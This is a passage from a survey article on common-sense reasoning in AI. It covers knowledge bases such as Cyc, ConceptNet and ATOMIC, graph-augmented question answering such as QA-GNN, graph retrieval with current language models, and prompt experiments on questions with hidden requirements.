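ist(France, cars drive on the right)

These don't conflict, because each applies only in its own context. Other rules, called lifting rules, carry information from one context to another. Some copy it unchanged, so "stop at a red light" can pass from a general road traffic context to the contexts for both countries. Others convert it. A speed limit of 30 in the British context becomes 48 in the French one, because British signs use miles per hour and French signs use kilometres per hour.

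Cyc, the hand-built collection mentioned earlier, uses this idea on a large scale. Its staff group statements that share assumptions, such as a country, a period or a work of fiction, into microtheories. A microtheory inherits statements from more general ones and should not contradict itself, but it may contradict other microtheories. For example, one can state that there are no vampires while another, about the novel *Dracula*, states that the Count is a vampire.

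Microtheories also partly answer Bar-Hillel's objection, because a program can limit its search to those that apply to the problem. But it needs a way to tell which ones apply. A driverless car can use its location to tell whether it is in Britain or France, but a question typed into a chatbot doesn't come with its context labelled. Most of the work in answering the car wash question would be deciding that the context is "getting a car serviced" and not "short trips on foot".

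### Who writes the facts

Cyc is one of many sources of common-sense knowledge. Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) also list ConceptNet and ATOMIC. The three differ greatly in who wrote their facts and how much their formats can express.

Experts on Cyc's staff write its common-sense knowledge by hand, in a formal language that can express general rules, exceptions and contexts. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984. In 1995 he estimated that it had taken 100 person-years and produced about a million statements. Cyc has since grown much larger, but its owner, Cycorp, keeps most of it private.

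Volunteers wrote the sentences from which ConceptNet was first built. Between 1999 and 2016, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called Open Mind Common Sense invited anyone to type everyday facts into a website, such as "a coat is used for keeping warm". A program matched the sentences against patterns and turned them into assertions like (coat, used for, keeping warm). Liu and Singh (2004) report in *ConceptNet* that 700,000 sentences from more than 14,000 people produced 1.6 million assertions, but about 1.25 million of these state only that two phrases are related in some way. The overview *How to gather and represent machine readable commonsense knowledge?* reports that ConceptNet later reached 21 million assertions in over 85 languages. Most of the growth came from importing Wiktionary, an online dictionary, so the added assertions are largely facts about words.

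For ATOMIC, published in 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues paid online workers to write about roughly 24,000 everyday events. Given an event such as "X pays Y a compliment", the workers wrote why X might do this, what X would need to do first, how Y would feel and what might happen next.

In the same year, Antoine Bosselut and colleagues used ATOMIC and ConceptNet to train a language model, COMET, to write such facts. Given an event and a type of question, COMET writes an answer, even for events that no worker has described. Human raters accepted 77.5% of its ATOMIC-style answers, compared with 86% of the workers' answers.

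In 2021, Peter West and colleagues introduced symbolic knowledge distillation, a method in which a language model writes most of the facts instead of people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a few examples of events and had it write many more, then had it write causes and effects for each event. This produced about 6.5 million statements. People judged a sample of 10,000, and the researchers used these judgements to train a smaller network, the critic, to predict which statements people would accept. Raters accepted about 79% of the statements before the critic filtered them and 96% after the strictest filtering.

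| Collection | Written by | Size | Accuracy check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc (1995) | Experts | About 1 million statements | Little published | Slow and expensive to extend |
| ConceptNet (2004) | Volunteers, with automatic extraction | 1.6 million assertions | Raters gave about 90% of the original sentences at least 3 out of 5 for truth | Few conditions or exceptions; many vague associations |
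| ATOMIC (2019) | Paid workers | 880,000 facts | Raters accepted 86% | Mostly short events involving people |
| West and colleagues' filtered collection (2021) | GPT-3, with a critic | 2.5 million statements | Raters accepted 96% | Only what GPT-3 could already write |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the raters answered different questions. In the study by West and colleagues, a statement could pass even if it was only sometimes true. Such a statement may be good enough for suggesting what might happen next, but not for a rule that a program applies without exception.

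The format of a fact matters as much as its accuracy. The fact (bird, capable of, fly) leaves out the exception for penguins, and (car wash, used for, washing cars) leaves out the requirement that the car be there. Cyc's language can express both the exception and the requirement, but an expert has to write them. A collection written by a language model is inexpensive to produce, and people can inspect and correct it, but it may add little to what a stronger model has already learned.

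### Context is open-ended

Stankovic considers a system that has information about gravity and is told that someone has dropped an object. The system may infer that the object falls quickly to the ground, but this could be wrong if the person is lying down, scuba diving, in space or on a trampoline, or if the object is a feather on a windy day. If 20 such circumstances can each be present or absent, there are 2^20 combinations, or more than a million. Stankovic conjectures, without proving it, that handling every case is intractable, which in complexity theory means that the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

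Default reasoning weakens the argument, because the designers don't have to write a rule for every combination of circumstances. If the circumstances act independently, one default and 20 exceptions are enough. But circumstances often interact. A feather drifts down slowly in air but falls as fast as a hammer on the Moon, so the exception for feathers needs its own exception. A program with defaults will also miss exceptions that nobody thought of. If its rules don't cover scuba diving, it will draw the usual conclusion about a diver's dropped torch without flagging any uncertainty.

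### People disagree about what is obvious

Stankovic also asks whether people agree enough about common sense to make it worth building in. He cites a 2024 study by Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts and reports that agreement was around 80% for simpler matters such as facts about technology, but close to 50% where human behaviour and social norms were important.

The study actually had 2,046 people recruited online rate 4,407 written statements, although he describes it as a study of whether people thought the output of AI systems made sense. According to Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, the statements included 581 from ConceptNet, 697 from ATOMIC, 709 popular sayings and 668 claims from political campaign emails. Each person saw 50 statements and was asked whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

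Whiting and Watts combined the answers into a score for each statement. If p is the share of people who agree with it, the consensus is

c = 2 × |p − ½|

which is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all give the same answer. Awareness, a, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The score is √(c × a). Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give the example "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed and 21 expected others to agree, so c is 0.73, a is 0.95 and the score is 0.83.

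Stankovic describes his two figures as agreement but does not give the measure behind them, which makes a big difference to what they mean. If 68% of people agree with a statement and 70% correctly predict the majority view, the statement's score is 50%. A score near 50% for social norms could therefore mean that most of them have a clear majority view.

Facts scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on average, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. Liu reports high scores for technology, natural science and geography, and low ones for philosophy, social science and religion. People were good at judging how many others would agree on technical topics. But they overestimated agreement on religion, according to *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania lab where Whiting and Watts did the work.

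One response would be to give each group of people its own microtheory. But CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* reports little variation by race or political leaning, so the study gives little guidance on how to draw the groups. Nguyen and colleagues split the raters at random into two halves, whose scores for the same statements had a correlation of only 0.60. The low correlation is partly noise, because only about 12 people in each half rated each statement.

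The choice of statements also makes disagreement look like a bigger problem than it is for most practical purposes. Almost half the people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it, but a program can advise someone about washing a car without settling that question. Disagreement matters more for an assistant that has to judge what is polite or fair.

The people who write the facts may also not notice when others disagree with them. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, for any true share up to about 80%. Experts may likewise overestimate agreement when they write a rule into Cyc because they think everyone knows it.

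Language models learn from many people's writing, but they do not reliably reflect how much people disagree about common sense. Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 models, many of them now old, and treated the probability that each model assigned to "yes" as the share of a simulated population that would agree. The best correlation with the human scores was 0.43. Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where people were divided, so a collection of facts written by such a model could easily present one side of a disagreement as common sense.

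### Restricting the domain

Stankovic proposes to address both problems by narrowing the domain. In a system that looks after an elderly person living alone, the designers can write down which medicines the person has to take, the maximum doses and what counts as an emergency. They will miss some rare cases but will know which ones they have covered. He suggests that people may also agree more within a narrow domain, which is plausible for medicine, where professional guidelines already settle many questions. He describes a design for such systems but reports no experiments testing it.

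McCarthy thought this gave up too much. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he objects that researchers who settle for bounded problems leave people to do part of the work that a program with human-level intelligence would have to do itself. Narrow systems can also depend on common sense from outside their domain. McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* discusses MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. It would have prescribed two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the diarrhoea first. MYCIN was safe to use for cholera only because a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea too.

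Narrowing the domain works best when the designers control the system's input, as they do in a program that checks prescriptions against a list of dangerous drug combinations. The developers of a general chatbot don't have that control, because the user chooses the subject and decides what to leave out.

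## Adding facts from a knowledge graph to a neural model

Before ConceptNet can help a language model answer a question, a program has to select the relevant facts and pass them to the model. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test from 2019, includes a question about where a revolving door is both a convenience and a security measure. The options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York, and the right answer is a bank.

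Oltramari and colleagues wrote a program that searches ConceptNet for facts linking the question to each option. It accepts a ConceptNet phrase if more than half of the phrase's words appear in the question or the option. Here it found a fact placing revolving doors at every one of the five options, which doesn't help to choose between them. For the bank it also found (bank, related to, security). For the department store it found (security, is a, department), which has nothing to do with shops. A network that receives these facts still has to learn that the one about banks is relevant and the one about departments isn't.

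### QA-GNN, step by step

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, gave this job to a graph network, a neural network that passes information along the links of a graph. Their system takes one option at a time and goes through five steps:

1. It finds the entities. A program matches words in the question and the option to entries in ConceptNet, such as "revolving door", "security" and "bank".
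2. It retrieves connected facts. The program collects everything on paths of up to two links between those entities. Going one link further would bring in more than 400 entries per question on average.
3. It scores their relevance. A language model, RoBERTa, reads the question, the option and the name of each entry, and estimates how probable the name is in that context. An entry like "river bank" should score low. The system keeps the 200 best.
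4. It encodes the graph. The system adds one more node, which stands for the whole text of the question and option, and links it to the entities from the first step. Each node holds a list of 200 numbers. In each of five rounds, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours: *new numbers = old numbers + f(sum of weight × message from each neighbour)*. Training sets the function f and the rules for computing weights and messages, which take account of the type of link and the relevance scores.
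5. It combines the graph with the text. A small network turns RoBERTa's encoding of the text, the final numbers of the text node and a summary of the graph into a single score.

The system repeats this for the other four options and chooses the one with the highest score. Training adjusts RoBERTa and the graph network together.

RoBERTa alone answered 68.7% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, and QA-GNN answered 73.4%. Some earlier graph networks had not improved accuracy. But on the test's public leaderboard, QA-GNN scored 76.1%, behind UnifiedQA at 79.1%. UnifiedQA, a language model about 30 times larger, used no graph and had more training data.

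Yasunaga and colleagues also tested questions containing words such as "not" and "unlikely", on which RoBERTa scored 54.2% and QA-GNN 58.8%. Most of that gain disappeared when they removed the links between the text node and the rest of the graph. One question was what a round brush is an example of if it isn't used for hair. RoBERTa answered "hair brush", while QA-GNN correctly answered "art supply". QA-GNN still got a question with a double negation wrong.

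### What Oltramari and colleagues encoded

Oltramari and colleagues had used a simpler method a year earlier. Their system rewrites each fact as a rough sentence, such as "revolving door at location bank", and a network learns how much weight to give each sentence when it reads the question. This raised the accuracy of a model based on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, from 64.1% to 67.3%. Accuracy rose to 69.0% when they trained BERT beforehand on the volunteers' sentences used to build ConceptNet.

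Training on ATOMIC instead lowered accuracy to 61.2%. ATOMIC mostly covers people's motives and reactions, and it helped with questions about what people want, though there were only 55 of those. Oltramari and colleagues conclude that outside knowledge helps only when it is the kind needed to answer the questions.

ConceptNet had a built-in advantage on CommonsenseQA. The dataset's developers took a concept from ConceptNet and three others linked to it, then asked people to write a question that only one of the three would answer. Oltramari and colleagues note that their program recovered the facts behind the revolving door question. People don't start from ConceptNet when they ask a chatbot a question, so the same search may find much less.

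Their other project was about driving. They built a knowledge graph from nuScenes, a public collection of 850 drives of 20 seconds each, with labels for objects and events at every half second. The graph has almost 6 million facts about which objects and events a scene includes, when and where it took place, and which object takes part in which event. They then used a method called TransE to turn the graph into lists of numbers that a neural network can use. For each fact (h, r, t), TransE adjusts the numbers so that

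h + r ≈ t

If a particular car has the numbers (2, 1) and the relation "takes part in" has (1, 3), the event "stopped car" should end up near their sum, (3, 4). Things that play similar roles get similar numbers. When Oltramari and colleagues searched for the two most similar moments from different drives, the search returned one with a row of barriers and one with a row of stopped cars. The two look different, but both have a line of still objects along the road.

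They measured how well the numbers preserved the facts in the graph, and showed the barriers and the stopped cars as an illustration. They did not test whether any of this helps a car to drive. The graph also lacks the local knowledge they wanted cars to have, such as which roads ice over, because the labels in nuScenes don't include it.

*From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) describes a newer system that answers questions about nuScenes scenes. A symbolic program answers the unambiguous questions directly from a graph of the scene, and a language model answers the rest using retrieved facts. Accuracy improved with both language models tested. The test covered only ten scenes and assumed that the car had perceived everything in them correctly, so it did not measure perception, the hardest part of driving.

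### Turning the graph into practice questions

Facts from a graph can also be used to train a model before it is asked any questions. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2020) turns facts into multiple-choice questions and trains language models on them. The fact (losing weight, used for, being healthier) becomes the question "losing weight is for", with "being healthier" as the right answer. The program takes wrong answers from other facts with the same relation, in this case "embedded software" and "buying things in store". It rejects a wrong answer if its source fact shares a key word with the question, or if the graph lists it as a correct answer.

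ATOMIC yielded 535,000 training questions, and a combination of ConceptNet and other graphs yielded 157,000. During training, the model learned to score the right answer better than each wrong one by a set margin. It was then tested on five common-sense benchmarks without seeing any of their training questions.

| Test | RoBERTa | After practice on all the graphs | After training on the test's own questions |
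|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 67.4% | 78.5% |
| Social IQA | 47.3% | 63.2% | 76.6% |
| Physical IQA | 67.6% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Abductive NLI (explaining how a story got to its ending) | 65.5% | 70.5% | 85.6% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 60.9% | 79.3% |

The two largest gains are on CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, which draw on ConceptNet and ATOMIC respectively. But the facts can't account for all of the improvement. Practice on questions made from ATOMIC alone raised the CommonsenseQA score to 64.2%, although ATOMIC contains little about the objects and places in most CommonsenseQA questions. When Ma and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same ATOMIC material as plain sentences with missing words, it scored 43.8%, slightly worse than with no extra training. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from practice at choosing between answers.

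Gaps in the graphs also produced bad questions. For one question about what a person can do, the answer choices were costing several thousand dollars, expressing boredom and checking the snow level. Ma and colleagues point out that all three are valid, but the graph listed only one. When they kept only the questions that were hard for RoBERTa, many of those were unfair in this way, and the results mostly got worse.

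After this kind of training, the model no longer uses the graph, so it runs faster than QA-GNN. But nobody can correct it by editing a fact or see which facts led to an answer.

### Do the models use the facts?

QA-GNN and similar systems seem transparent because researchers can trace which links got the most weight. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested whether those links matter in the way people would assume. They trained a model with the original ConceptNet, then altered every fact in the graph without retraining the model. A model that relies on the facts' meaning should do worse after this change.

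They corrupted the graph in several ways, such as swapping relations between facts at random and deleting all but ten of the facts. They also trained a program by trial and error to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping the model's accuracy as high as possible. The table gives results for MHGRN, an earlier graph network than QA-GNN. OpenBookQA is a test of elementary science.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
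|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Graph network's output replaced with zeros | 54.0% | 66.4% |

To interpret such figures, *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) subtracts the score with no graph from the score with a shuffled graph. Any gain that remains after shuffling can't come from what the facts mean. On OpenBookQA, 5.3 points of the 6-point gain remain when the relations are swapped. Even with the graph network's output set to zero, 4.4 points remain, perhaps because training alongside a graph had improved the part of the model that reads the text.

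On CommonsenseQA, random swapping eliminated the gain, so the model did depend on something in the relations there. But a little over half of the gain remained when the trained program made the relations implausible, so that something can't have been quite what a person would look for. For a question about someone who chose not to print his cards, the original graph linked "print" to "handwritten" as its opposite. In the altered graph, the relation was "does not desire", and the model still answered correctly. Raman and colleagues also asked people whether the links the model weighted most heavily were relevant to the question. The ratings were close to zero even for the original graph.

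Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, asked how simple a graph network can be. They could remove large parts of QA-GNN and two similar systems, including the numbers that describe what each node is, without losing accuracy. They then built a replacement that does little more than count links. It gives each link a value between 0 and 1, which depends only on the relation and on whether the nodes at either end come from the question, the option or elsewhere. It then sums these values and adds the total to the language model's score for the text.

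Suppose a simplified counter has learned weights of 0.5 for "at location", 0.3 for "related to" and 0.1 for "is a". For the revolving door, the bank scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the department store scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the other three options score 0.5. The counter picks the bank without any information about what a bank, a door or security is. The bank would still score 0.8 if the question were where a revolving door is *not* a security measure, so only the text score could correct the answer.

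The Graph Soft Counter has about 3,000 trainable parameters, while QA-GNN's graph component has 2.8 million. On the same CommonsenseQA questions, the counter scored 74.5% and QA-GNN scored 73.4%. Even a small network fed a simple count of each type of link reached 74.1%. The Graph Soft Counter also did better than QA-GNN on OpenBookQA.

Counting may work so well partly because of how CommonsenseQA was built. Three of the five options for each question have a direct link to its main concept, while the other two need not have one, so counting links could help rule those two out.

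QA-GNN gained 4.7 points over RoBERTa, and the counter gained 5.8, so a gain of this size isn't evidence that a network followed the links from "revolving door" to "security" to "bank" as a person might. QA-GNN may do so on some questions, and its results on negation suggest that it may do more than count. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. To find out, researchers have to change the facts while keeping the question the same.

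### Graph retrieval with current language models

The experiments above used language models with a few hundred million weights. Current systems usually drop the graph network and put the retrieved facts in the language model's input, an approach known as GraphRAG (graph retrieval-augmented generation). Their language models are much better at reading comprehension, so the older results don't show how these models use the facts.

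Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 factual questions based on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. In one condition, each question came with 50 true facts, including the chain of facts leading to its answer and others about related things. In other conditions, the models got another question's facts or none. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of the answer match the correct one.

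| Facts in the input | Told to use only these facts | Free to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Another question's | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The right facts clearly helped. The models scored 0.30 with no facts and no restriction, and about twice that with the correct facts. However, Canedo built the sets of facts from the known answers, so these scores leave out the mistakes a real search would make.

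The facts surrounding the important ones made no measurable difference. In a test with four of the models, Canedo kept the chain of facts leading to the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated ones, and the score changed by only 0.003. Because the chain was long, the unrelated facts filled only about half of the space. The order of the facts didn't matter either, and neither did the notation, as long as the names of the relations were readable. Facts written as ordinary sentences did as well as facts in formal graph languages. That comparison covers only ways of writing the same facts, so it doesn't show whether a search through ordinary documents would have worked as well.

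When given the wrong facts, models that were free to use their own knowledge scored 0.55 on questions they could answer without help and 0.006 on the rest. GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong facts than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.03. The instructions in the two conditions differed a little, which may explain part of this. Models told to use only the facts scored near zero, but this is less worrying because the score mostly reflects refusals to answer, as instructed.

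An early version of Canedo's study seemed to show that graph facts hurt performance on questions that needed three or four steps, a finding Canedo retracted. The models with facts had been told to use only those facts, while the models without them could answer from memory. When both groups had the same restriction, the facts helped on questions of up to three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive, with only 12 questions. Anyone who removes the facts and the instruction together can make the same mistake, and readers can't detect it from the published scores.

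Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested whether a model can tell when the facts aren't enough. They took 4,028 questions from a set based on Wikidata and gave each one five different graphs. One of their examples asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris:

- The intact graph links Paris to France and France to the euro.
- The broken graph lacks one of these links, so the right response is that there is not enough information.
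- The third graph adds a tempting alternative, the French franc, as a former currency.
- The fourth adds well-connected but irrelevant entries, such as Europe and Berlin.
- The last replaces the euro with the franc, and the model should follow the graph and answer "franc".

A test with only the intact graph cannot show whether a model that answers "euro" got the answer from the graph or from its training data. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the expected answer 57.2% of the time across the five versions. With the broken graph, the expected answer was that the facts were insufficient, and the model chose it 55.4% of the time. Some of its errors there would be fine in normal use, since a person who asks about France's currency wants the answer "euro" even if the graph has a gap.

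Pham and colleagues then gave the model hints about which facts were relevant. This helped when the graph still supported an answer but hurt when a link was missing, because the remaining facts were still relevant to the question. They got better results by training a separate network to estimate whether the whole graph was sufficient. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system answered that there was not enough information. Accuracy rose to 67.9% on graphs with a missing link and to 62.8% overall, but the system now refused too often when the graph contained tempting alternatives.

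The same distinction applies to common sense. For the car wash question, a search would easily find (car wash, used for, washing cars), which is relevant but not enough to answer it.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models make more use of the relations between entities. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment in which models used 15 to 18 facts per problem to propose scientific hypotheses. The controls included random facts, facts with scrambled relations, and entity names without relations. Gemini made the strongest and most consistent use of the relations, Llama-3.1-70B gained less, and scrambled relations easily disrupted the much smaller Mistral-7B. Names alone did not produce the same results as the full facts. Since the facts could include a proposed intervention and its claimed outcome, a model might do well partly by repeating them.

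None of these 2026 experiments tests everyday common sense, and the benefit may not extend to it. Retrieval helps most when it supplies information the model lacks. Canedo cites a clinical study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru in which graph facts helped only when the knowledge was missing from the model's training. A company's private records and last week's road closures are information of this kind. Retrieval is a poor fit for the car wash question, because a model can get it wrong even when it has the relevant fact.

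## Stating the missing context in a language model's prompt

The easiest way to supply missing context is to write it into the prompt. A developer can add facts, a rule, or an instruction to work out the goal and its preconditions before answering. Because this takes no training or extra software, it is also the baseline that a more elaborate hybrid should beat. A knowledge graph or solver isn't worth adding if the same model does at least as well with a few extra sentences in its prompt.

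Written context works because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text so far:

P(next word | the prompt and everything written since)

If the model opens with its recommendation, the prompt is the only text it can use. If it first writes "the goal is to get the car to the car wash", that sentence becomes part of the text it is continuing and makes "drive" more likely, even though the sentence adds no information the model lacked.

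But the added sentence only shifts the odds. Suppose a model scores +5 on Li and colleagues' scale, where positive scores favour walking. If the sentence lowered the score by 3, the model would still choose walking over driving 88% of the time. If it lowered the score by 6, the model would choose walking 27% of the time. No sentence is certain to reduce this to zero, because no part of the system checks answers against the rule and rejects those that break it.

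### Writing down the goal first

Jo noticed that InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program built on a language model, recommended driving to the car wash when ordinary chatbots recommended walking. Its prompt had several parts, and in February 2026 Jo tested them separately and together to find out which was responsible. One part was STAR, a framework job applicants use to structure their answers. It has the model describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Jo ran each of six prompts 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the car wash 100 metres away.

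| Prompt | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0 of 20 |
| Role (an expert adviser) | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and some background notes | 20 of 20 |

The facts were that a user called Sarah was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Jo argues that these facts were enough to answer correctly, and that the model needed structure more than information. The gap between 6 and 17 out of 20 is too large to put down to chance. But the facts left out the requirement, so the experiment doesn't show that stating it would fail. Jo also credits the facts with adding 10 percentage points to STAR's score and the notes with adding another 5, but the differences between 17, 19 and 20 out of 20 could easily be chance.

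Jo thinks STAR worked because of the task step. The model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. This fits the explanation above, though the model might also have been more likely to describe the task in terms of the car when it was already likely to answer "drive". Jo did not test a plain instruction to think step by step, which might have worked as well.

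Responses took only slightly longer with STAR, typically 7.9 seconds compared with 7.6 seconds with the role alone. STAR may make mistakes harder to correct, but four failures are too few to be sure. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, the model changed its answer in two of the three failures with STAR, but not in the single failure with STAR and the facts. Without STAR, it nearly always changed its answer.

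### The same framework in a longer prompt

Jo re-examined InterviewMate in March because it had started recommending walking. Its prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compares this production prompt with the ten-line STAR prompt from February, this time using Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. With the production prompt, which contained the same four STAR steps, it recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

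The production prompt gives the model the role of a job candidate, an instruction to "lead with specifics" and a suggested length of 30 to 60 words for most answers. According to Jo, such instructions make the model state its conclusion before it reasons. In one test outside the scored trials, the reply began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be driven to the destination and ended by recommending driving.

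That reply illustrates the explanation well, but it wasn't typical. Jo also checked whether each scored answer mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. None did with one profile, and only 7 of 20 did with the other. So in most trials the model never reached the right conclusion, rather than reaching it too late. The word limit or the job-candidate role could explain this just as well as the order of the answer. Jo did not remove the instructions one at a time or try prompts of intermediate length.

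Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so the comparison doesn't show how much STAR contributed to the model's perfect score. Jo also ran the trials with extended thinking off. A model that reasons before answering might be less affected by an instruction to put the conclusion first.

Jo withdrew the earlier suggestion that the February results supported InterviewMate's design. Whatever caused the drop, an instruction that works in a short prompt may not work in a long one, so developers have to retest it as other people add lines.

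### Asking for a feasibility check

STAR is a general framework. Wu and colleagues tried instructions aimed directly at the failure that SaliTrap measures, which is going along with an impossible premise. They put each of three instructions in front of all 1,145 questions:

- The open check asks whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the basic requirements of the task. If they don't, the model should say so and not continue.
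- The two-step check asks for a one-sentence verdict, feasible or infeasible. The model should then explain and stop, or carry on with the task.
- The warning says that the question may contain a hidden premise that is impossible in reality, and asks the model to judge this first.

The table shows how often each model avoided the trap and, in brackets, how often it did the task without any objection.

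| Instruction | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% (27.1%) | 13.4% (43.0%) |
| Open check | 57.4% (0.4%) | 42.5% (5.0%) |
| Two-step check | 43.8% (0.2%) | 32.1% (1.2%) |
| Warning | 47.8% (5.1%) | 34.7% (12.2%) |

All three instructions greatly helped both models, and the open check helped most. The two-step check almost eliminated answers that raised no objection, but it was the least effective of the three at getting the models to avoid the trap. It included an instruction to stop if the premise was infeasible, but nothing enforced this. In 56% of GLM-5.1's answers and 67% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, the model showed some awareness of the problem but then did the task anyway or refused without a sound explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format sometimes produces a perfunctory verdict that has no effect on the rest of the answer.

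Every SaliTrap question has an impossible premise, so these figures can't measure whether the instructions also make models object to sensible requests. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of side effect with CORE-100's paired questions, where a model loses points for applying a requirement that doesn't hold. They gave four models three instructions: to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal down into steps or resources.

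Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction produced a statistically reliable improvement. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's score by 0.04, from an already high 0.84. When told to list conditions, GPT-5.4 identified real requirements about as well as before, but it was 5 percentage points more likely to apply requirements that didn't hold. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, was much more harmful. It made DeepSeek R1 31 percentage points more likely to choose the demanding option unnecessarily, and the model's score fell to about 0.53.

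An overall accuracy figure can obscure such effects. On an earlier, less controlled set of 500 questions, listing conditions raised the share of questions that Llama 4 Scout got right in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. All of the improvement came from questions whose hidden requirement Li and colleagues had removed. On questions that had one, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

These results don't contradict Jo's. Three of the four models in the CORE-100 trial already identified more than 90% of the real requirements, so the instructions could improve little, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had missed the requirement every time. But Jo did not ask about buying a gift card at the car wash, when walking would be sensible, so STAR may also have made the model more likely to recommend driving in such cases.

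Stating the requirement itself worked better for models that tended to miss it. Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared it with an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's fabric cover. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, and by at most 7 for the other models. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect.

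A model can also rely too heavily on a stated requirement. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade answers and gave it a description of each question's hidden requirement, for example that a drive-through requires a vehicle. They kept the same description for versions of the questions in which the requirement no longer applied. GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

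### Rules that contradict what a model has learned

In the car wash question, the added context agrees with what the model already knows. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of the programming language C, together with formal rules for every operation, and asked for the final value of each variable. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols exchange meanings. Plus means subtract and minus means add, while "greater than" and "less than" also trade places. Take this program:

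a = 7 + 2

if a > 6 then b = a + 1, else b = a − 1

Under the ordinary rules, a is 9 and b is 10. Under the swapped rules, a is 5. The condition now means "a is less than 6", which is true, so b = a + 1 applies and gives 4. A model that reads the ">" the usual way will take the other branch and get 6.

Another version replaces the familiar symbols with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare ancient script, so the model can learn their meanings only from the rules. Before the main test, Thimmaiah and colleagues checked whether the models could match formal rules to plain-language descriptions. Most did this almost perfectly, so they could probably read the notation.

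The table shows how often five of the models got every variable right on 162 programs adapted from human-written code.

| Model | Ordinary meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

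Most of the models did much better with rare symbols than with familiar symbols that had new meanings. Step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. It raised Llama's score under the ordinary rules from 25% to 77%, but the model's score under the swapped rules fell from 5% to 2%.

QwQ's score on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71% when the rules of the same language were written in a different formal notation. Learned habits can't fully explain the low score, since the swapped meanings were the same in both notations.

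Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect score shows that a model can follow rules that contradict its training, but its accuracy fell on harder programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the ordinary rules and 39% under the swapped ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked the models for a complete record of the rules applied and the intermediate values in the human-written programs. Seven of the 11 models never got one entirely right, and Gemini's best result was 35%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

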